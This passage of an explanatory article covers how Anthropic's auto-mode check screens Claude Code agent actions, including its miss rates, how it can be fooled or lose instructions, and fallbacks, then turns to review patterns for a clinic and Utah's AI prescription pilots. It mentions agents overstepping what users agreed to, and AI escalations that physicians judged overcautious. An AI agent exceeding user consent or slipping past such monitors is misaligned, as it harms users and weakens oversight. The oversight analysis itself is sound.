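Anthropic built the check in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons about that action before deciding whether to block it. In Anthropic's tests, the filter alone blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 per cent of real cases where an agent had overstepped. Adding the second stage cut wrong blocks to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent, a risk Anthropic accepted in order to interrupt users far less often.

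The check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to win approval. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's shared history.

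The check is designed never to approve certain categories of action, such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. A company can also add its own forbidden categories. These prohibitions are firmer than an instruction typed into the conversation. Anthropic warns in its documentation that the check can lose an instruction such as "don't push" when the software shortens a long conversation, and recommends a fixed rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

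After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the pending action, so one careless approval is enough to restart it. The fallback also counts only blocks, so it offers no protection when the check lets dangerous actions through. In runs with no way to ask anyone, the blocked action doesn't happen and the agent carries on.

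On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. According to the current documentation, recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan, in both the terminal and VS Code. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start with manual approval unless they choose otherwise.

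Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Some of the customers in Vorwerck's article do so, and others don't let auto mode approve messages. For example, a platform engineering manager at Garner Health excluded emails and Slack messages to other people. Anthropic presumably chose satisfied customers for this article, so it shows how people can combine the patterns but not how many do.

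### Who is the owner when software approves?

When the check lets a command through, no person has considered it. Responsibility for it falls to people who made decisions earlier or will make them later, because neither the check nor the agent can bear it.

The developer who gave the agent its task still owns the code change that she releases. As Kunsman put it, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." She now supervises the agent instead of authorising each command, and she answers for the access she gave it, the limits she set and what she did once she could have known that something was wrong.

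A new default can change a developer's role without her or her employer deciding on it. Claude Code shows a notice the first time a session starts in auto mode by default, but showing it to one developer doesn't establish who at the company accepted the change. An administrator can switch auto mode off for the whole organisation, so someone should sign the decision to leave it on and be responsible for which actions still need a person. Anthropic, as the designer, is responsible for how well the check works.

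### One inbox, four patterns

The clinic can apply the same reasoning to its inbox, step by step.

| Step | Pattern | What the person does | Named owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting messages and booking appointments | Monitor-and-respond | Follows the list, rereads one in ten messages that the AI sorted as routine, and corrects mistakes | The duty nurse |
| Answering a medical question | Draft-and-review | Reads the message and the medication list before the draft, then edits and sends the reply | The patient's doctor |
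| Renewing a prescription | Propose-and-confirm | Sees the drug, the dose, recent test results and the date of the last visit, then answers yes or no | The patient's doctor |
| Ordering a drug that interacts dangerously with another | Gate-and-block | Changes the drug, or approves the combination | The doctor for choosing the drug, the duty pharmacist for releasing it |
| Running the whole arrangement | – | Decides which pattern applies to each step and tests it with seeded errors | The medical director |

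The AI could sort a message about chest pain into the appointment requests, and the clinic couldn't undo the delay. The software should therefore send any message that mentions chest pain, bleeding or similar signs straight to the nurse, however the AI has sorted it.

Suppose the patient on warfarin writes about her infection on a Friday evening. The AI classifies her message as a medical question and drafts a reply and an order for the usual antibiotic. The doctor improves the wording, overlooks the warfarin and sends both. The prescribing software holds the order and the part of the reply telling her to take the drug, and alerts the doctor and the on-call pharmacist. The pharmacist phones the doctor, who chooses another antibiotic and corrects the reply, and the AI books a blood-clotting test for Monday.

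The clinic needs a pharmacist on call because a hard stop can delay urgent treatment. If the hard stop had failed because the medication list didn't load, the doctor would still have to explain why she chose the drug, and the medical director would have to explain why the software released an order it couldn't check.

The combination also makes the workload manageable. Suppose the clinic receives 300 messages a day: 170 about appointments and other routine matters, 70 medical questions and 60 prescription requests. The gate holds six of the prescription requests. If doctors spend four minutes on each draft reply to a medical question and 90 seconds on each of the 54 ordinary renewals, they need about six hours, compared with 20 if they spent four minutes on every message. The nurse spends 17 minutes on her sample, and the pharmacist spends half an hour on the held orders.

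### Utah's prescription renewals

An organisation can begin with close review and relax it as the AI builds a track record. Utah is trying this with prescriptions. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend certain state rules for companies that test AI under agreed conditions, and in October 2025 it signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's AI to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

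| Patients | What physicians review | Nearest pattern |
|---|---|---|
| The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Propose-and-confirm |
| The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the AI has issued it | Monitor-and-respond |
| Everyone after that | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month | Monitor-and-respond, for a sample only |

At every stage, the AI has to pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can ask for one.

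In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and escalated the other 28 per cent. Physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the recommendations and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They considered 31 per cent of the escalations overcautious.

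At these rates, the AI would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests, and a physician would want more information about 65 of those. Once physicians review prescriptions only after they go out, those 65 would go out before a physician could ask for it. However, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a public page about the pilot, rates the risk in the disagreements reported in the pilot's early months as minor to moderate at most, and mentions no serious incidents.

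The agreement rate is weaker evidence than it looks. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and the sample was small. They also judged each case from information that the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the physician might agree with the renewal because neither knew about it. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the state's medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is a fair benchmark for judgement, but two physicians who read the same incomplete history will both miss what it leaves out. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

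### Who objects

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of that licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. They argued that a renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and complained that they had learned of the agreement only after it took effect. Utah officials refused in the Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That answers the objection to the current stage, but much of the board's concern was about the later stages.

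The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, opposed moving to renewal without a physician's prior approval until independent evidence shows that it is safe. It warned that agreement rates alone can't establish safety, that reviewers may trust the AI too much, and that it was unclear who would be accountable for harm.

The agreement supports the concern about accountability. The state promised not to discipline a clinician whose only part in a renewal is to be its "named prescriber". The patient would see the name of someone who might have made no decision about the prescription and would not have to answer to the licensing authority for it. The agreement leaves patients free to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service claimed that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever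 was greater.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals, but with stricter conditions for riskier drugs. Under the proposal, Doctronic would stop renewing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, its AI would ask about bleeding, interacting drugs and planned operations, and send the case to a physician if the patient answered yes to any question. The company would also hold these renewals until current laboratory values were on file, and require a physician visit at about day 90. These requirements are hard checkpoints that would stay in place however good the AI's overall record became.

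The office defends the pilot partly by pointing out that new patients in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment, and that people who go without their medicine can be seriously harmed. This supports offering the service, but patients already get it with a physician's review included. For the move to later review, *w* is only the extra time the physician takes.

Cost is also a reason to reduce review. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that Doctronic charges $4 per renewal. If a physician costs $2 a minute, two minutes of review would use up the whole fee.

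Utah has changed parts of the design for newer pilots. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI prescribes acne creams and gels. Physicians review prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 afterwards, then review at least a tenth of prescriptions each month. A physician chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews, though each prescription still carries the name of a clinician who didn't write it. A second renewal pilot, run by August AI, starts with lower-risk drugs, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. August AI needs the regulators' written approval before it reduces human review.

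### How long a record has to be

Written approval is a better safeguard than a patient count, because 250 patients are too few to reveal rare errors. If physicians find no dangerous renewals among 250, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2 per cent (roughly three divided by 250). If they catch only a third of dangerous renewals, as the physicians in Biro's study did with faulty drafts, the rate could be as high as about 3.6 per cent.

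The pilot also covers about 190 drugs, so 250 patients with one renewal each would average little more than one renewal per drug. The signed agreement counts patients across the whole system, although Becker's Hospital Review, citing Politico, reported a threshold of 250 prescriptions for each class of drug, which would be much more informative. The agreement lists measures for each stage, such as how often the AI agrees with physicians, but sets no figure that the AI has to reach. Officials told the board that the AI must show consistent safety before the next stage begins.

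The monthly sample at the last stage would find rare errors slowly. If one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous and the AI issues 1,000 a month, a physician who reads a tenth of them will find a dangerous one about every ten months. By the time the physician reads it, the patient may have been taking the drug for weeks.

The clinic can use the cost rule to decide how long a record it needs for each drug. Suppose a doctor's 90-second review of a renewal costs $3 and catches 90 per cent of dangerous renewals. For an allergy tablet, where a wrong renewal costs perhaps $100, 300 renewals without a dangerous error are enough. Even if the true rate is 1 per cent, the review is worth only 90 cents, so the medical director can sign a change to monitor-and-respond, and reverse it if errors appear. For a blood thinner, where a wrong renewal could cost $50,000, the review is worth $3 or more unless fewer than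 one renewal in 15,000 is dangerous. The clinic would need about 45,000 renewals without a dangerous error to show that the rate is that low, so its doctors should keep confirming blood thinner renewals.
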